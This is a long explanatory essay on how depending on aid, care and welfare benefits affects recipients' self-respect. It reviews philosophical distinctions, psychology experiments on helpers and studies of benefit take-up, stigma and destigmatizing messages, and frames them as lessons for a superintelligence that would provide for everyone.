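# How Depending on Aid and Care Affects Self-Respect, and What This Suggests About a Superintelligence That Provides Everything

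## What self-respect is and how studies measure it

Nearly everyone depends on other people's support at some stage, whether as a child, a patient, a benefit claimant, a refugee or an old person who cannot wash alone. Somebody has to decide who gets this support, what it includes and how they receive it. A ministry, a charity or a nurse may want to meet the need without harming recipients' self-respect, which is their sense that they have equal worth and live up to standards they accept. Some recipients come to think less of themselves, while others in similar positions do not. The same difficulty would arise if a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, provided for everyone.

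### Self-respect, self-esteem, dignity and stigma

In a 1977 paper, the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished recognition respect, which means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person, from appraisal respect, which is a good opinion of someone's character or conduct. Everyone has an equal claim to recognition respect, but people have to earn appraisal respect and can have more or less of it. People can also have both kinds of respect for themselves, or one without the other. *Three Kinds of Self-Respect in Rawls* (Crego, 2022) quotes Darwall's remark that someone may recognise their own standing "and still have a rather low opinion of oneself as a person".

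Self-respect includes both believing that you have the same rights as others and believing that you meet your own standards, and a provider can easily damage one without damaging the other. A man on disability benefit may be certain that he has the same rights as the official handling his claim and still feel ashamed that he no longer supports his family. His neighbour may be proud of how she raises her children, yet keep silent when the official insults her because she thinks people like her have no right to object. Politer officials would help her more than him, because he is ashamed of not meeting his own standard.

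The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on respect describes one form of recognition self-respect as respect for oneself as an agent, someone responsible for the direction of their own life. The entry lists the "slothfully dependent" among the people who may lack this respect. That phrase doesn't cover people who are dependent without being slothful, but a recipient of aid or care who has absorbed the ideal of directing their own life may not make that distinction.

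John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), counted self-respect among the primary goods, the things a rational person wants whatever else they want. He defined it as a secure conviction that one's plan of life is worth carrying out, and confidence in one's ability to do so. He later specified that the primary good is the social bases of self-respect rather than the attitude itself. Those bases include political rights, resources and the messages institutions convey about citizens' relative worth. A benefit office therefore controls some of the bases of self-respect, though it cannot provide the attitude itself.

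Commentators have mostly read Rawls's notion as appraisal self-respect. Crego disagrees and finds that it also includes confidence in the value of one's chosen plan, which concerns the plan and not the person's standing or character. This matters because someone whose needs are fully met by others could feel that they are everyone's equal and behave decently, yet still doubt that anything they plan is worth the effort.

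Self-esteem is how favourably a person rates themselves, either in general or at a given moment, and it can rest on anything the person values. In Darwall's example, a good joke-teller may think well of himself for his jokes without thinking he is a good person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that some people have high self-esteem because they are successful thugs. Compliments might therefore raise recipients' self-esteem without giving them any reason for self-respect.

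Dignity also has two meanings. Sap and Stupak (2026), in *Dignity in mental health care*, distinguish the dignity that every human being has and cannot lose from the sense of dignity, which people gain or lose in their dealings with others. Stigma, the disapproval attached to a group or an act, can threaten that sense. In the process Sap and Stupak describe, a person first knows that others look down on a group, then accepts the low view as true, and finally applies it to themselves. Internalized stigma is the shame people feel at the end of this process, whereas anticipated stigma is the judgment they expect from others. Stigma need not damage self-respect, because a claimant can expect contempt and still think it undeserved.

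### What the common measures capture

The usual measure is the *Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale* (Rosenberg, 1965), which has ten statements. Respondents rate each one on a four-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement (University of Maryland, *Using the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale*). Each answer scores 0 to 3 points, so totals run from 0 to 30. One statement is about being a person of worth "at least on an equal plane with others", and another is a wish for "more respect for myself". The rest cover topics such as good qualities, usefulness and failure.

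Renger, Reinken and colleagues (2023), in *Why the belief in one's equal rights matters*, object that a single score of this kind hides the sense of equality by averaging it with other items. A recipient who moves from strong agreement to strong disagreement on the equality statement loses three points, but a one-point gain on each of three other statements would leave the overall score unchanged.

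Renger and colleagues therefore measure the belief in one's equal rights by itself, with four statements such as "In everyday life I always see myself as a person with equal rights". For appraisal self-respect, Clucas, Corr and colleagues (*Appraisal self-respect*, 2022) wrote seven statements on qualities such as moral courage, dignified behaviour and keeping to one's principles. Among about 700 adults, scores on these statements correlated at 0.58 with scores on Rosenberg's scale. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two scores do not rise or fall together.) When 289 people answered both the equal-rights and the appraisal statements, the correlation between the two was 0.47, but it dropped to 0.18 once Clucas and colleagues adjusted for general self-esteem. Darwall's distinction thus shows up in ordinary people's answers, and a study that reports only self-esteem misses much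 of both kinds of self-respect.

A single act of help may not change a person's general self-esteem. To measure short-lived changes, Heatherton and Polivy (1991) built a scale of 20 statements in *Development and Validation of a Scale for Measuring State Self-Esteem*. One statement, in UC San Diego's copy, is "I feel inferior to others at this moment". Other researchers collect momentary ratings in daily life. Participants in *Mirroring minds* (2025) rated how they saw themselves at that moment and then how others would appraise them. Having both ratings could help researchers distinguish internalized stigma from anticipated stigma. In *Identity in interaction* (2026), momentary self-ratings correlated at 0.77 with Rosenberg's scale, so they probably miss much of what that scale misses. They also have a limitation of their own, because a dip just after a favour is poor evidence about the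 effects of ten years of care.

Questions about shame come closer to measuring stigma, which one scale for benefit claimants divides into four parts. But these questions measure a feeling or an expectation, and a person may feel shame while firmly believing in their equal rights. Bodily signs have a similar limit. *Social evaluative threat across individual, relational, and collective selves* (Park, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of more than 200 studies in which people had higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol when others might judge their performance. Cortisol may therefore help detect the threat of judgment, but not what the person concludes about their own worth.

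Refusing help is a behaviour, so researchers can measure it without asking people how they feel. They can count non-take-up, which means not claiming a benefit one is entitled to, but it is hard to interpret. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, self-respect includes resenting disrespectful treatment and being ready to protest against it, so a claimant who walks out of a humiliating interview may be successfully defending their self-respect. Another person may stay away out of shame, and a third may never have heard of the benefit. Acceptance is no easier to interpret, since a hungry person may take food on almost any terms.

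Interviews can sort out some of these motives. *The silent burden of stigmatisation* (Simons, Houkes and colleagues, 2018) reports 17 interviews with Dutch people of low socioeconomic position, who described being treated as inferior, being recognisable as poor from their appearance and taking the blame for their money problems. A sample this small can show what an experience means to people but not how common it is.

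None of these methods measures whether people believe their plan of life is worth carrying out. All of them except counting refusals and measuring bodily signs also rely on the recipient's own account. Such accounts may miss a lack of self-respect, since many philosophers hold that people who regard their own interests as less important than other people's lack it, however content they are with the arrangement. A recipient whose ratings recover after some years of support may have regained what they had lost, or may have stopped expecting to get it back.

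### What dependence threatens

Even a perfect measure of self-respect would not show what makes dependence harmful. Van der Weele, Bredewold and colleagues looked for an answer in Dutch group homes for people with intellectual disabilities (*What is the problem of dependency?*, 2020). They shadowed care workers, asked them to explain their actions, and concluded that the workers were dealing with separate problems of self-determination, parity and self-worth.

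The workers talked mostly about self-determination, the resident's control over their own life. One of them always offers a resident called Ireen a choice of two soups, because a longer list makes her anxious. When residents cannot load a fork, workers load it and let them lift it. The staff also limit residents' control, for example by rationing another resident, Huub, to two cigarettes every two hours. Lack of control can affect more than self-respect. It can also lead to learned helplessness, in which people become passive after experiencing outcomes they cannot influence.

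Parity means being the helper's equal. A worker named Julius eats the same meal as the residents and explains that he is not above them. While a worker rubs cream into a resident's hands, the resident gets the chance to return the favour, and smiles. The workers support self-worth, the residents' opinion of themselves, through praise and encouragement, which they give almost constantly and not always sincerely. One worker calls out "beautiful!" while a resident sings loudly, apparently hoping he will stop.

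A remedy for one problem can make another worse. A worker who steps back to leave a resident in charge may lose the closeness that made the two feel like equals. Van der Weele and colleagues also describe a paradox in which all these efforts increase the dependence they are meant to ease, because the resident comes to rely on the worker for choices, company and confidence too. The study shows what care workers try to achieve, but it did not examine whether residents felt better as a result, and residents might have named other problems.

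The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which partly overlaps with ideas of self-respect. It describes three basic needs: autonomy (acting from one's own choice), competence (being effective at what one does) and relatedness (having close ties with others). The theory implies that support does the most good when it lets people meet all three needs, and can do harm when it meets a material need in a way that frustrates one of them.

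### Separating need from help

The most obvious difference between people who receive help and people who do not is that the recipients needed it. Illness, poverty and job loss can lower self-esteem by themselves, so simply comparing recipients with everyone else will make the help look responsible for that damage. The following table shows this with invented numbers for 200 people, whose self-esteem is scored from 0 to 30 on Rosenberg's scale.

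| | Helped | Not helped |
|---|---|---|
| In need | 80 people, average score 18 | 20 people, average score 16 |
| Not in need | 20 people, average score 26 | 80 people, average score 24 |

In each row, people who received help score two points higher than people who did not. Yet recipients average 19.6 overall and non-recipients 22.4, so help appears to lower scores by 2.8 points. This happens because four in five recipients were in need, compared with one in five non-recipients. The same error can exaggerate a real harm. If help had lowered scores by one point in each row, the overall averages would have shown a loss of 5.8 points.

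Comparing people within a row solves the problem only if they have about the same level of need. Often they will not, because among people whom an agency classes as needy, those who get help may be worse off than those who don't. Self-respect may also influence who asks for help, so part of the difference may have existed before any help arrived.

Real cases of dependence also involve how other people treat the person. *Too different to be equal* (2023) surveyed 173 people in Norway, and the 60 participants with disabilities reported lower self-respect than the rest. They also reported less respect from others in public, though not significantly less in private, and the statistical analysis linked their lower self-respect to this public treatment. Disabled people may need more help, receive more of it and meet more disrespect from strangers. A survey taken at one point in time cannot fully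 separate the effects of these factors, and people with low self-respect might also notice more slights.

The best remedy is a randomized trial, in which chance decides who receives the help. If a coin toss decided which of the 100 needy people in the table got help, the two groups would otherwise be alike on average, and their scores would differ by about the true two points.

Researchers often report such a gap in standard deviations to compare results from scales with different ranges. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. If the standard deviation here were five points, the two-point gain from help would be 0.4 standard deviations. For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers use percentage points. If the share of people who refuse a benefit falls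 from 20 to 15 percent, it has fallen by five percentage points, or a quarter of its earlier level.

A trial that compares help with no help cannot show which part of the help changed recipients' self-respect. Money may come with a long form, an interview and a suspicious official, and any of these could be responsible if self-respect falls. To test the effect of the interview, for example, researchers have to give both groups the same money and randomly assign only who is interviewed.

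## Predicting when help will lower self-esteem

In the 1970s social psychologists began running experiments in which everyone faced the same small difficulty and only the help or the helper differed. The results looked contradictory, because similar help lowered some recipients' self-esteem and raised that of others. In 1982 Jeffrey Fisher, Arie Nadler and Sheryle Whitcher-Alagna proposed an explanation, the threat-to-self-esteem model. In *A developmental model of recipients' reactions to aid* (1992), Shell and Eisenberg still described it as the field's dominant framework and adapted it to children, whose ideas about themselves and other people are still developing.

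### The threat-to-self-esteem model

Suppose a woman finishes a report for a colleague who has fallen behind. He has one less task, and he may take her help as a sign that she cares about him. He may also take it as a sign that she is more capable than he is, and feel that he has failed to manage on his own. In the model, most help has both positive and negative elements like these. It is supportive if the care and practical benefit matter more to the recipient, and threatening if the apparent inferiority and dependence matter more.

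Whether help lowers self-esteem depends on features of the helper, the help and the recipient. The man would probably mind less if the woman had ten more years of experience, if she had only formatted his tables, or if he had never thought of himself as a good writer.

Under the model, recipients who feel threatened by help rate themselves lower, dislike the helper, turn down further help and try harder to manage alone. Recipients who feel supported react in the opposite way, which includes trying less hard to manage alone. Judging a scheme by how soon people stop using it can therefore mislead. The man may learn to write faster because the favour humiliated him, and a manager who saw only the faster reports would think the favour had done him good.

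Nadler and Fisher revised the model in 1986 because a threat to self-esteem does not always make people try harder. They added perceived control, the recipient's belief that their own actions can change their situation. Threatened recipients with high perceived control work to end their dependence. Those with low perceived control also feel bad but keep taking the help because they see no way to do without it. A laid-off accountant who expects to find work and a woman with a progressive muscle disease may both find help humiliating, but only the accountant can expect to stop needing it by trying harder. If the woman never complains or refuses help, her carers may wrongly assume that it doesn't hurt her.

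### Experiments on the helper

Fisher and Nadler (1974), in *The Effect of Similarity Between Donor and Recipient on Recipient's Reactions*, varied whether participants received aid and whether the potential helper was similar to them. Aid from a similar person lowered participants' state self-esteem and self-confidence, while aid from a dissimilar person raised both. Fisher and Nadler attributed this to social comparison, which means judging one's own abilities against other people's. For example, a beginner at chess feels worse about losing to another beginner than to a grandmaster, because he learns little about his own ability from losing to a grandmaster.

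Two years later, the same researchers studied the effect of the helper's wealth. In *Effect of donor resources on recipient self-esteem and self-help*, Fisher and Nadler (1976) used a game in which players invested tokens, and looked at players who had few left. Some received tokens from a player who had many, and some from a player who had nearly as few as they did. Others faced a rich or a poor player who gave them nothing. These last groups matter because a rich player's presence alone might make a poor player feel inferior.

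In a game where players invested tokens, those who received aid from a rich player rated themselves lower than those who received none, and they tended to do more to help themselves afterwards. Those who received aid from a poor player rated themselves higher and did less to help themselves. The ratings covered qualities such as intelligence and self-confidence, but also niceness, which is unrelated to investing.

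Help from a similar person did harm in the 1974 experiment, but help from someone as poor as the recipient did good in the 1976 one. One way to reconcile these results is that comparison hurts most when the helper is similar enough to the recipient to invite it but has done better. A player with few tokens has not done better, and giving some of them away is stronger evidence of goodwill. If this is right, when a charity recruits former clients as helpers, their shared background may not spare recipients' feelings, and volunteers who have since done well may be the hardest to take help from.

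These results are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. Sandstrom, Schmader and colleagues point out in *A Social Identity Threat Perspective on being the Target of Generosity* that the 1976 experiment and many others of the period had fewer than 20 participants per condition. The original researchers also treated some differences as real although they were not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them. With 20 people in each of two groups, the true difference must be about 0.9 standard deviations for an experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and few effects in social psychology are that large. When small experiments do produce striking results, they tend to exaggerate the effect.

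### Recipients with high and low self-esteem

In a third experiment, Nadler, Fisher and Siegfried Streufert (1976) found that aid from a person with similar attitudes lowered the self-ratings of recipients with high self-esteem but not of those with low self-esteem.

The usual explanation is that needing help is inconsistent with the self-image of people who think of themselves as capable, whereas people who already think poorly of themselves learn nothing new from it. Later experiments fit this account, because help hurt self-esteem more when the task tested an ability the recipient cared about. A good cook might resent advice on a sauce but gladly accept help with her tax return.

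One could also predict the opposite, that people with low self-esteem are more vulnerable because they have fewer other successes to fall back on. Newsom and Schulz (1998), in *Caregiving from the recipient's perspective*, studied 276 physically disabled people, on average 77 years old, whose spouses helped them. Nearly 40 percent reported some distress at being helped. The predictors of a bad reaction included lower self-esteem, fatalism and how much control people felt they had.

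The two studies may disagree because their situations differ. A student who takes a few tokens from a stranger can forget it by evening unless it contradicts something he is proud of. A woman whose husband dresses her every morning cannot easily forget his help, and years of it may have lowered her self-esteem before anyone measured it. The role of control in Newsom and Schulz's results also fits the 1986 revision. A provider therefore cannot safely reserve tact only for people who seem insecure, or only for people who seem proud.

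### Reactance, equity and attribution

Other theories explain bad reactions to help without making self-esteem central. According to reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm set out in 1966, people resent losing a choice, so help can annoy them when the helper decides something for them. In equity theory, people want what they get from a relationship to be in proportion to what they put in, so a favour they cannot return leaves them feeling indebted. Attribution theory explains a recipient's reaction by why they think they needed help and why they think the helper gave it.

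These theories often make the same predictions, but they differ in the following case. A man has run out of money, and a neighbour brings him groceries he has not asked for. The table shows how each theory predicts he will react if one detail of the case changes.

| Change to the case | Reactance | Equity | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has to ask for the groceries | Better, because he chose to have them | No difference | Worse, if he blames himself for being short of money |
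| He can mend the neighbour's bicycle in return | No difference | Better | Little difference |
| He lost his money when his employer went bankrupt, not by gambling | No difference | No difference | Better |

In *Recipient reactions to aid* (1980), Morto-Corse and Carver tested the first and last rows of the table. Participants sought less aid when they attributed their need to themselves than when they attributed it to outside causes. In a second experiment, participants obtained less aid when they had to seek it than when they could accept it without asking. This result favours attribution over reactance, although some participants may not have asked because asking takes more effort than accepting. Morto-Corse and Carver had expected asking to deter only those who blamed themselves, but they found that pattern only among participants who were habitually self-conscious.

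Unrequested help can also lower self-esteem. Sandstrom and colleagues review several experiments in which unrequested help with a task had this effect, including one in which a White student helped a Black student. Reactance could explain this, but so could attribution, because people who get help before they have shown a need for it may infer that the helper expected them to fail. A routine offer that everyone receives and can easily decline avoids this implication, and it also spares people from having to admit to a difficulty by asking.

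Chung's doctoral dissertation, *Factors Determining the Perception of a Helper* (1972), was an early attempt to test several of these ideas together, and it found no difference between conditions. In two experiments, one with 96 women and one with 96 men, Chung's assistant posed as a fellow participant and helped each person with a task. Chung varied whether the helper stood to gain from helping, whether the help implied that the participant was incompetent, and whether the participant would be able to help in return. Participants rated the helper favourably in every condition.

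The threat-to-self-esteem model can accommodate all three theories because it treats lost choice, an unpaid debt and self-blame as features that make help more threatening. This makes the model a convenient checklist, but also hard to refute. If recipients of unrequested help feel fine, a defender can say that the help's supportive features must have outweighed its threatening ones. To test the model properly, researchers have to predict which features will outweigh the others before they see how recipients react.

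### Newer evidence

Few researchers have repeated the original experiments with preregistered plans, which commit them to an analysis before they see the data. Sandstrom and colleagues ran four larger studies on a related question, whether a generous gift feels worse when the giver is better off.

In one of them, 218 students received either $5 or $8 out of $10 from another student, who was working for the researchers and had filled in a form to appear wealthy. Students who received $8 felt less happy than those who received $5, and felt more shame, embarrassment and similar emotions. These negative emotions were mild, however, with an average rating of 1.7 on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much").

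In another experiment, 142 students each received $8, and a randomly chosen group first exchanged information about social status with the giver. Those who learned from this that the giver ranked higher were more likely to think the giver felt sorry for them, with an average pity rating of 3.7 out of 7, compared with 2.4 for the rest. But they reported no more shame or embarrassment than the others, and rated themselves as about equally competent.

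In the remaining studies, 331 and 426 adults recalled a real gift they had received. Needing the gift did not reduce the effect of the giver's higher status, and people who had needed it more remembered feeling more embarrassed. Whether the recipient had asked for the gift also seemed to make no difference, but only 32 of the 331 people in the first group had asked, too few to be sure. In the group of 426, a richer giver reduced recipients' pleasure more if they felt similar to the giver, but this did not happen in the group of 331.

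Across all four studies, a giver's higher status raised the sense of being pitied by 0.63 standard deviations and negative feelings such as shame by only 0.17. Sandstrom and colleagues found no clear sign that recipients' self-esteem fell, but an experiment would need about 540 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.17, far more than either of their laboratory studies had. Recipients seem to notice that a richer giver may look down on them, but they don't seem to adopt that view themselves. This is closer to what the previous section called anticipated stigma than to a loss of self-esteem.

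The prediction that recipients will dislike the helper has the weakest support. Sandstrom and colleagues found no clear evidence for it, Chung's participants liked the helper throughout, and even in the 1974 experiment people rated givers more favourably than non-givers. Refusing help causes resentment more reliably. In *Material Aid And Social Attraction* (1971), participants represented six imaginary countries that did or did not receive aid from a seventh. They liked the seventh country much less when it denied aid, especially if their need was great, but only slightly more when it gave aid. An agency that withholds help to protect people's pride may therefore cause more hostility than one that helps clumsily.

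Mixed reactions also appear outside the laboratory. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Feeling Gratitude and Depletion*, followed 127 employees of a Chinese bank for ten working days. On days when colleagues helped them more, employees felt more grateful but also more drained and less able to concentrate. Gratitude was associated with helping others and being loyal to the bank, while feeling drained was associated with behaviour such as daydreaming or mocking a colleague. Hard days might explain part of this, since they leave people both tired and in need of help. One of the three questions that measured help also asked whether employees owed their colleagues favours, so the study partly measured indebtedness. Still, it suggests that gratitude for help does not cancel its unpleasant effects, and that asking only about gratitude will miss part of what recipients feel.

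How people see the help they get may matter more than how much they get. In *The Right Support*, Baker surveyed 99 full-time employees over five weeks and found that their view of the help's quality was important in predicting their well-being at work. Whether the help made them feel competent and what it seemed to imply about their status were also key to their reactions.

Helpers may be poor judges of when their help will lower someone's self-esteem. In a study reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Can I Help?*, 120 students sent a supportive message to someone at their university. The 50 recipients who answered found the messages warmer and less awkward than the senders had expected, though the other 70 may have felt differently or never seen them. People make a similar error when they disagree with someone. *Misunderstanding interpersonal costs from expressing opposing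 views* (Chen and Lu, 2025) reports a series of studies with 2,094 participants, in which people who voiced an opposing view overestimated how badly the listener would take it. They thought more than the listener did about the threat to the listener's self-esteem, and less about the useful information. If helpers make the same mistake, a designer of a superintelligence who imagines how recipients feel will see threats that recipients do not, and would do better to ask them.

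Most of this research leaves out the help that people depend on longest. According to a grant application listed on Grantome, a database of research funding, friends and relatives give most help, while most experiments study strangers. Many of the experiments also lasted under an hour and used students, who could leave afterwards and didn't rely on the help for basic needs such as food.

### A checklist for designers

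The following questions apply the model to a planned scheme. They draw partly on *The Psychological Predicament of the Recipients* (Lou and Xie, 2024), a review that explains bad reactions to help in terms of both helpers' behaviour and recipients' beliefs.

1. Does the help imply that recipients are incompetent? Staff should find out what a person can do before doing it for them. Several experiments support this, though Chung found no effect on liking for the helper.
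2. Does it replace something recipients take pride in? If so, they should keep that task where possible and get help with others.
3. Do helpers look richer or more successful than recipients, and does the contrast come up when they meet? Leaving it out of the conversation should reduce the feeling of being pitied, which is the best-supported effect here. It may do little for self-esteem.
4. Are helpers and recipients alike enough to compare themselves? The old experiments suggest caution about successful peers, but the newer results are inconsistent.
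5. Do people have to ask, and can they say no? A routine offer with an easy refusal spares them both the request and the assumption that they cannot cope.
6. What reason do letters and staff give for the need? If a factory closure or an illness caused it, they should say so. Recipients who blame themselves may take less help than they need.
7. Can recipients choose what kind of help they get, and give something back? Lou and Xie link the lack of choice to a weaker sense of autonomy, and the lack of any chance to give back to indebtedness.
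8. Can recipients change their situation by their own efforts? Where they can, a fall in claims may mean that they feel humiliated, not that they have recovered. Where they cannot, continued use of the help says little about how they feel, so someone has to ask them.

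## Deciding who qualifies for support and who can see that they receive it

Universal benefits go to everyone in a broad group, such as all children or all people over 67, while means-tested benefits go only to people whose income or wealth is below a limit. Claiming a means-tested benefit therefore amounts to declaring that you are poor. The threat-to-self-esteem model suggests that this declaration will hurt some people, and hurt them more if they have to make it in front of others. Economists have looked for signs of this harm since at least the 1980s, often by studying benefits that people were entitled to but never claimed.

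### What unclaimed money can show

Unclaimed benefits puzzled economists, who usually assume that people prefer more money to less. In 1970 almost a third of the American families entitled to the main cash benefit for poor families with children did not take it. In 1983 the economist Robert Moffitt explained this by adding stigma to the standard model of choice. People in his model dislike being on welfare, and they claim a benefit only if its value to them outweighs that dislike.

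Suppose 100 people are each entitled to $200 a month, and the monthly amount each would give up to avoid the stigma of claiming is spread evenly between $0 and $250. The 80 people who would give up less than $200 claim, and the other 20 do not. If the government raises the benefit to $225, ten more people claim. An economist who sees only the number of claims can infer that 20 people would give up $200 a month to avoid the stigma, and that ten would give up $225.

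Other explanations can produce the same figures. Perhaps nobody feels stigma, but 20 people have never heard of the benefit. The economist could probably rule this out, because those 20 would not respond to the increase. But if the deterrent were queueing and collecting documents, and people needed between $0 and $250 to put up with it, claims would still rise from 80 to 90. Non-take-up can show that something deters people, and changes in the benefit can show how strongly, but the economist can't tell from either whether the deterrent is shame or paperwork.

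*Take-up of Social Benefits* (Castell, Gurgand and colleagues, 2024) puts the possible obstacles to claiming benefits into one formula. A person claims if b + ε − c − s > 0, where b is the benefit, ε is the person's error about how much they would get, c is the burden of applying and s is the stigma.

Suppose a woman is entitled to $200 a month but thinks she would get $150, so her ε is −$50. For her, the time and trouble of the forms are equivalent to losing $60, and the stigma to losing $100. Claiming is worth $200 − $50 − $60 − $100 to her, which is −$10, so she doesn't claim. She would claim if someone told her the right amount, if someone filled in the forms for her, or if the stigma disappeared. So if she claims in a trial that gives her help with the forms, we can't conclude that she felt no shame.

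Castell and colleagues ran a trial of this kind with 60,000 French job seekers, inviting a random half to meet social workers who would check what they were entitled to and help them apply. Attending a meeting made people 31 percent more likely to start receiving a new benefit. The increase came from benefits that the social workers' own offices administered. Claims for health benefits, which people had to apply for elsewhere, did not rise. If the meetings had worked mainly by relieving shame, those claims should have risen too. In a separate trial, an email with a link to an online benefit calculator had no clear effect. Paperwork seems to have been the main obstacle for these job seekers, though some may have been in the same position as the woman in the example.

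*How Costly is Welfare Stigma?* tries to separate the psychological burden of food assistance from the time burden, using a model of how people decide how much to work and which benefits to claim. It estimates that the psychological burden is at least as large. Such estimates depend heavily on the model's assumptions, so studies that vary stigma or visibility more directly are better evidence.

### When other people can see the claim

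In *Social Observability and Demand for Transfers*, Fafchamps and Sadou Zouleya (2026) designed an experiment in which neither ignorance nor paperwork would keep people from applying for support. They invited 392 people from poor neighbourhoods of Abidjan, in Côte d'Ivoire, to sessions of about 11 people, nearly all of them strangers. Participants earned money from a lottery or a guessing game. They could then apply for an extra 3,000 CFA francs, about five hours' average pay, which only the three lowest earners in each session could receive. Everyone was told about the payment, and applying meant answering yes to one question. In some sessions people applied in private. In others they raised their hands, and the researchers wrote each applicant's made-up name and earnings on a board.

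Claims fell by 31 percentage points when people had to apply in public. That is a large effect, given that the participants were strangers who used false names and were unlikely to meet again. It was stronger among people who tend to see things from others' point of view, which suggests that expecting to be judged kept people from applying.

Participants did not know whether they had earned little enough to qualify, so some may have kept their hands down to avoid looking greedy. Others may have wanted to keep a poor score off the board. The experiment also did not measure what participants thought of themselves, so it is evidence that they expected stigma, not that they lost self-respect.

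In about half of the sessions, participants could first give part of their earnings to the fund. Applications were a further 10 percentage points lower in these sessions, but in the main analysis chance could explain the difference. It was statistically significant, at 11 points, only when Fafchamps and Sadou Zouleya adjusted for how much each person had earned. They had not preregistered the study, so readers can't check whether they planned this adjustment before seeing the results.

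Applications were rarest, at 38 percent, in sessions where people applied in public, participants had been able to pay into the fund, and earnings came from the guessing game, which rewarded skill. With only about 50 people in each combination of conditions, the results are too irregular to establish that people are most ashamed to take their neighbours' money when their poverty looks like their own fault. In the lottery sessions, for example, having to apply in public deterred fewer people when participants had paid into the fund than when they had not.

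*Stigma in Welfare Programs*, by Celhay, Meyer and Mittag, compares answers to US Census Bureau surveys with New York State's payment records from around 2010. In the larger survey, 25 percent of households that received SNAP, the main American food benefit, did not report it, and 59 percent of those that received cash welfare did not report that. These households knew about the benefit and had completed the forms, so ignorance and paperwork are unlikely to explain why they didn't report it, but forgetting is a likely reason.

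To separate shame from forgetting, Celhay and colleagues looked at how many neighbours received the same benefit. If shame comes from being unusual, people should hide a benefit less where it is common. Where the share of neighbours receiving a benefit was 10 percentage points higher, the share of recipients who failed to report it was 0.9 points lower for SNAP and 3.2 points lower for cash welfare. For SNAP, the pattern appeared when an interviewer asked the questions but not when people answered by post, as we would expect if they were hiding the benefit from the interviewer.

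Poorer neighbourhoods differ in many ways, so Celhay and colleagues also used distance from the nearest welfare office. Living far away makes claiming harder but should not make people less honest in a survey. This gave an estimate of 1.5 points for SNAP, close enough to the first figure to suggest that other differences between neighbourhoods do not explain the result.

This evidence is observational, and the two groups were not alike, because interviewers only contacted households that had not returned the postal form. The effect is also small compared with the 25 percent who failed to report SNAP, many of whom had probably just forgotten. But like the Abidjan experiment, it suggests that claiming is more embarrassing in front of others, and less so when they claim too.

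### Messages that try to reduce shame

A government that keeps its means test could instead try to change what people think claiming support implies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Jessica Lasky-Fink and Elizabeth Linos tested this in two US cities with rental assistance, which helps tenants pay overdue rent. *Essays on Participation in the Social Safety Net* (Lasky-Fink, 2023) describes the trials.

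In Austin, Texas, half of about 54,500 email addresses received plain information about the program. The other half received the same information with wording that stressed that falling behind on rent was nobody's fault and that the program was for all eligible residents. Of those sent the plain email, 2.0 percent clicked on a link to the application page, compared with 2.7 percent of those sent the destigmatizing one. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but people who clicked did not necessarily apply.

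The trial in Denver, Colorado, did count applications. It covered about 62,500 households that probably rented their homes, and some of them received a postcard.

| What the household received | Share that applied within eight weeks |
|---|---|
| No postcard | 0.53 percent |
| Plain postcard | 0.66 percent |
| Destigmatizing postcard | 0.73 percent |

The destigmatizing postcard did significantly better than no postcard, but that comparison combines the effect of the wording with the effect of learning about the program. Comparing it with the plain postcard isolates the effect of the wording. That difference was 0.07 percentage points and not statistically significant. The trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 0.2 points, so it neither confirms nor rules out a modest benefit.

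An online experiment suggests that the wording might work by reducing internalized stigma. Among 622 people with household incomes below $50,000, those who saw the destigmatizing postcard scored 0.3 points lower on a seven-point measure of this stigma. They also expected less judgment from others, but that difference was smaller and could be due to chance. In another online test, people found the destigmatizing postcard slightly less credible than the plain one. Lasky-Fink also wrote to about 276,000 Californian students about food assistance. Simpler wording raised applications by 7 percent, but adding phrases meant to reduce shame did not raise them further.

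Other attempts to reduce stigma have also had little effect. Lasky-Fink cites a 2015 study by Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli, which found that letters addressing one source of stigma did not meaningfully increase claims of a tax credit for low-paid American workers. Bhargava and Manoli noted that the credit carries less stigma than most benefits, so there may have been little shame for the letters to reduce. In the French trial, Castell and colleagues added an anti-stigma flyer to some of the invitations. The flyer changed neither attendance nor claims, but this was a weak test because the job seekers did not seem to remember it.

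Reassurance can backfire. Osman and Speer (2023), in *Stigma and Take-up of Labor Market Assistance*, ran two trials in Cairo that mostly concerned the low status of entry-level jobs rather than shame at receiving aid. In the first, recruiters on the street offered young people job training, and some added testimonials from former trainees, who said, for example, that their families now respected them more. On average, the testimonials changed the application rate by three percentage points or less, and none of the changes was statistically significant. But among the fifth of people whom a statistical model predicted would react worst, the testimonials about family and society lowered the rate by 15.5 percentage points.

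In the second trial, recruiters went from door to door to advertise a job fair. Some of them mentioned that people might look down on the jobs there, without offering any evidence against this view. Attendance fell by 12 points among the fifth of people predicted to react worst, although the average change was again too small to distinguish from chance. When recruiters added testimonials, the drop in the corresponding fifth was smaller and no longer statistically significant. A letter assuring people that claiming support is nothing to be ashamed of may likewise remind some of them that others look down on claimants.

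Osman and Speer also tested shame about aid directly by telling some people that the training was subsidized to help those in financial hardship. This had no significant effect. Welfare stigma may be weak in Cairo, or one sentence from a recruiter may not be enough to produce it.

### Comparing programs on a scale of stigma

Researchers in this field have often meant different things by stigma, which may be one reason their results conflict. Lasky-Fink, Linos and Wallace (2026), in *Stigma and the Social Safety Net*, therefore built a common scale. They asked a national sample of Americans how far they agreed with each of 49 statements. They then looked for groups of answers that tended to rise and fall together, kept 15 statements in four groups, and checked the result with a second sample.

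| Part of the scale | What it covers | Typical statement, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Societal stigma | Low opinions of recipients in general | Most recipients waste their money |
| Internalized stigma | Shame at being a recipient | I would think less of myself |
| General anticipated stigma | Judgment expected from other people | Others would see me as weak |
| Anticipated treatment stigma | Bad treatment expected when claiming or using the benefit | Staff would treat me badly when I applied |

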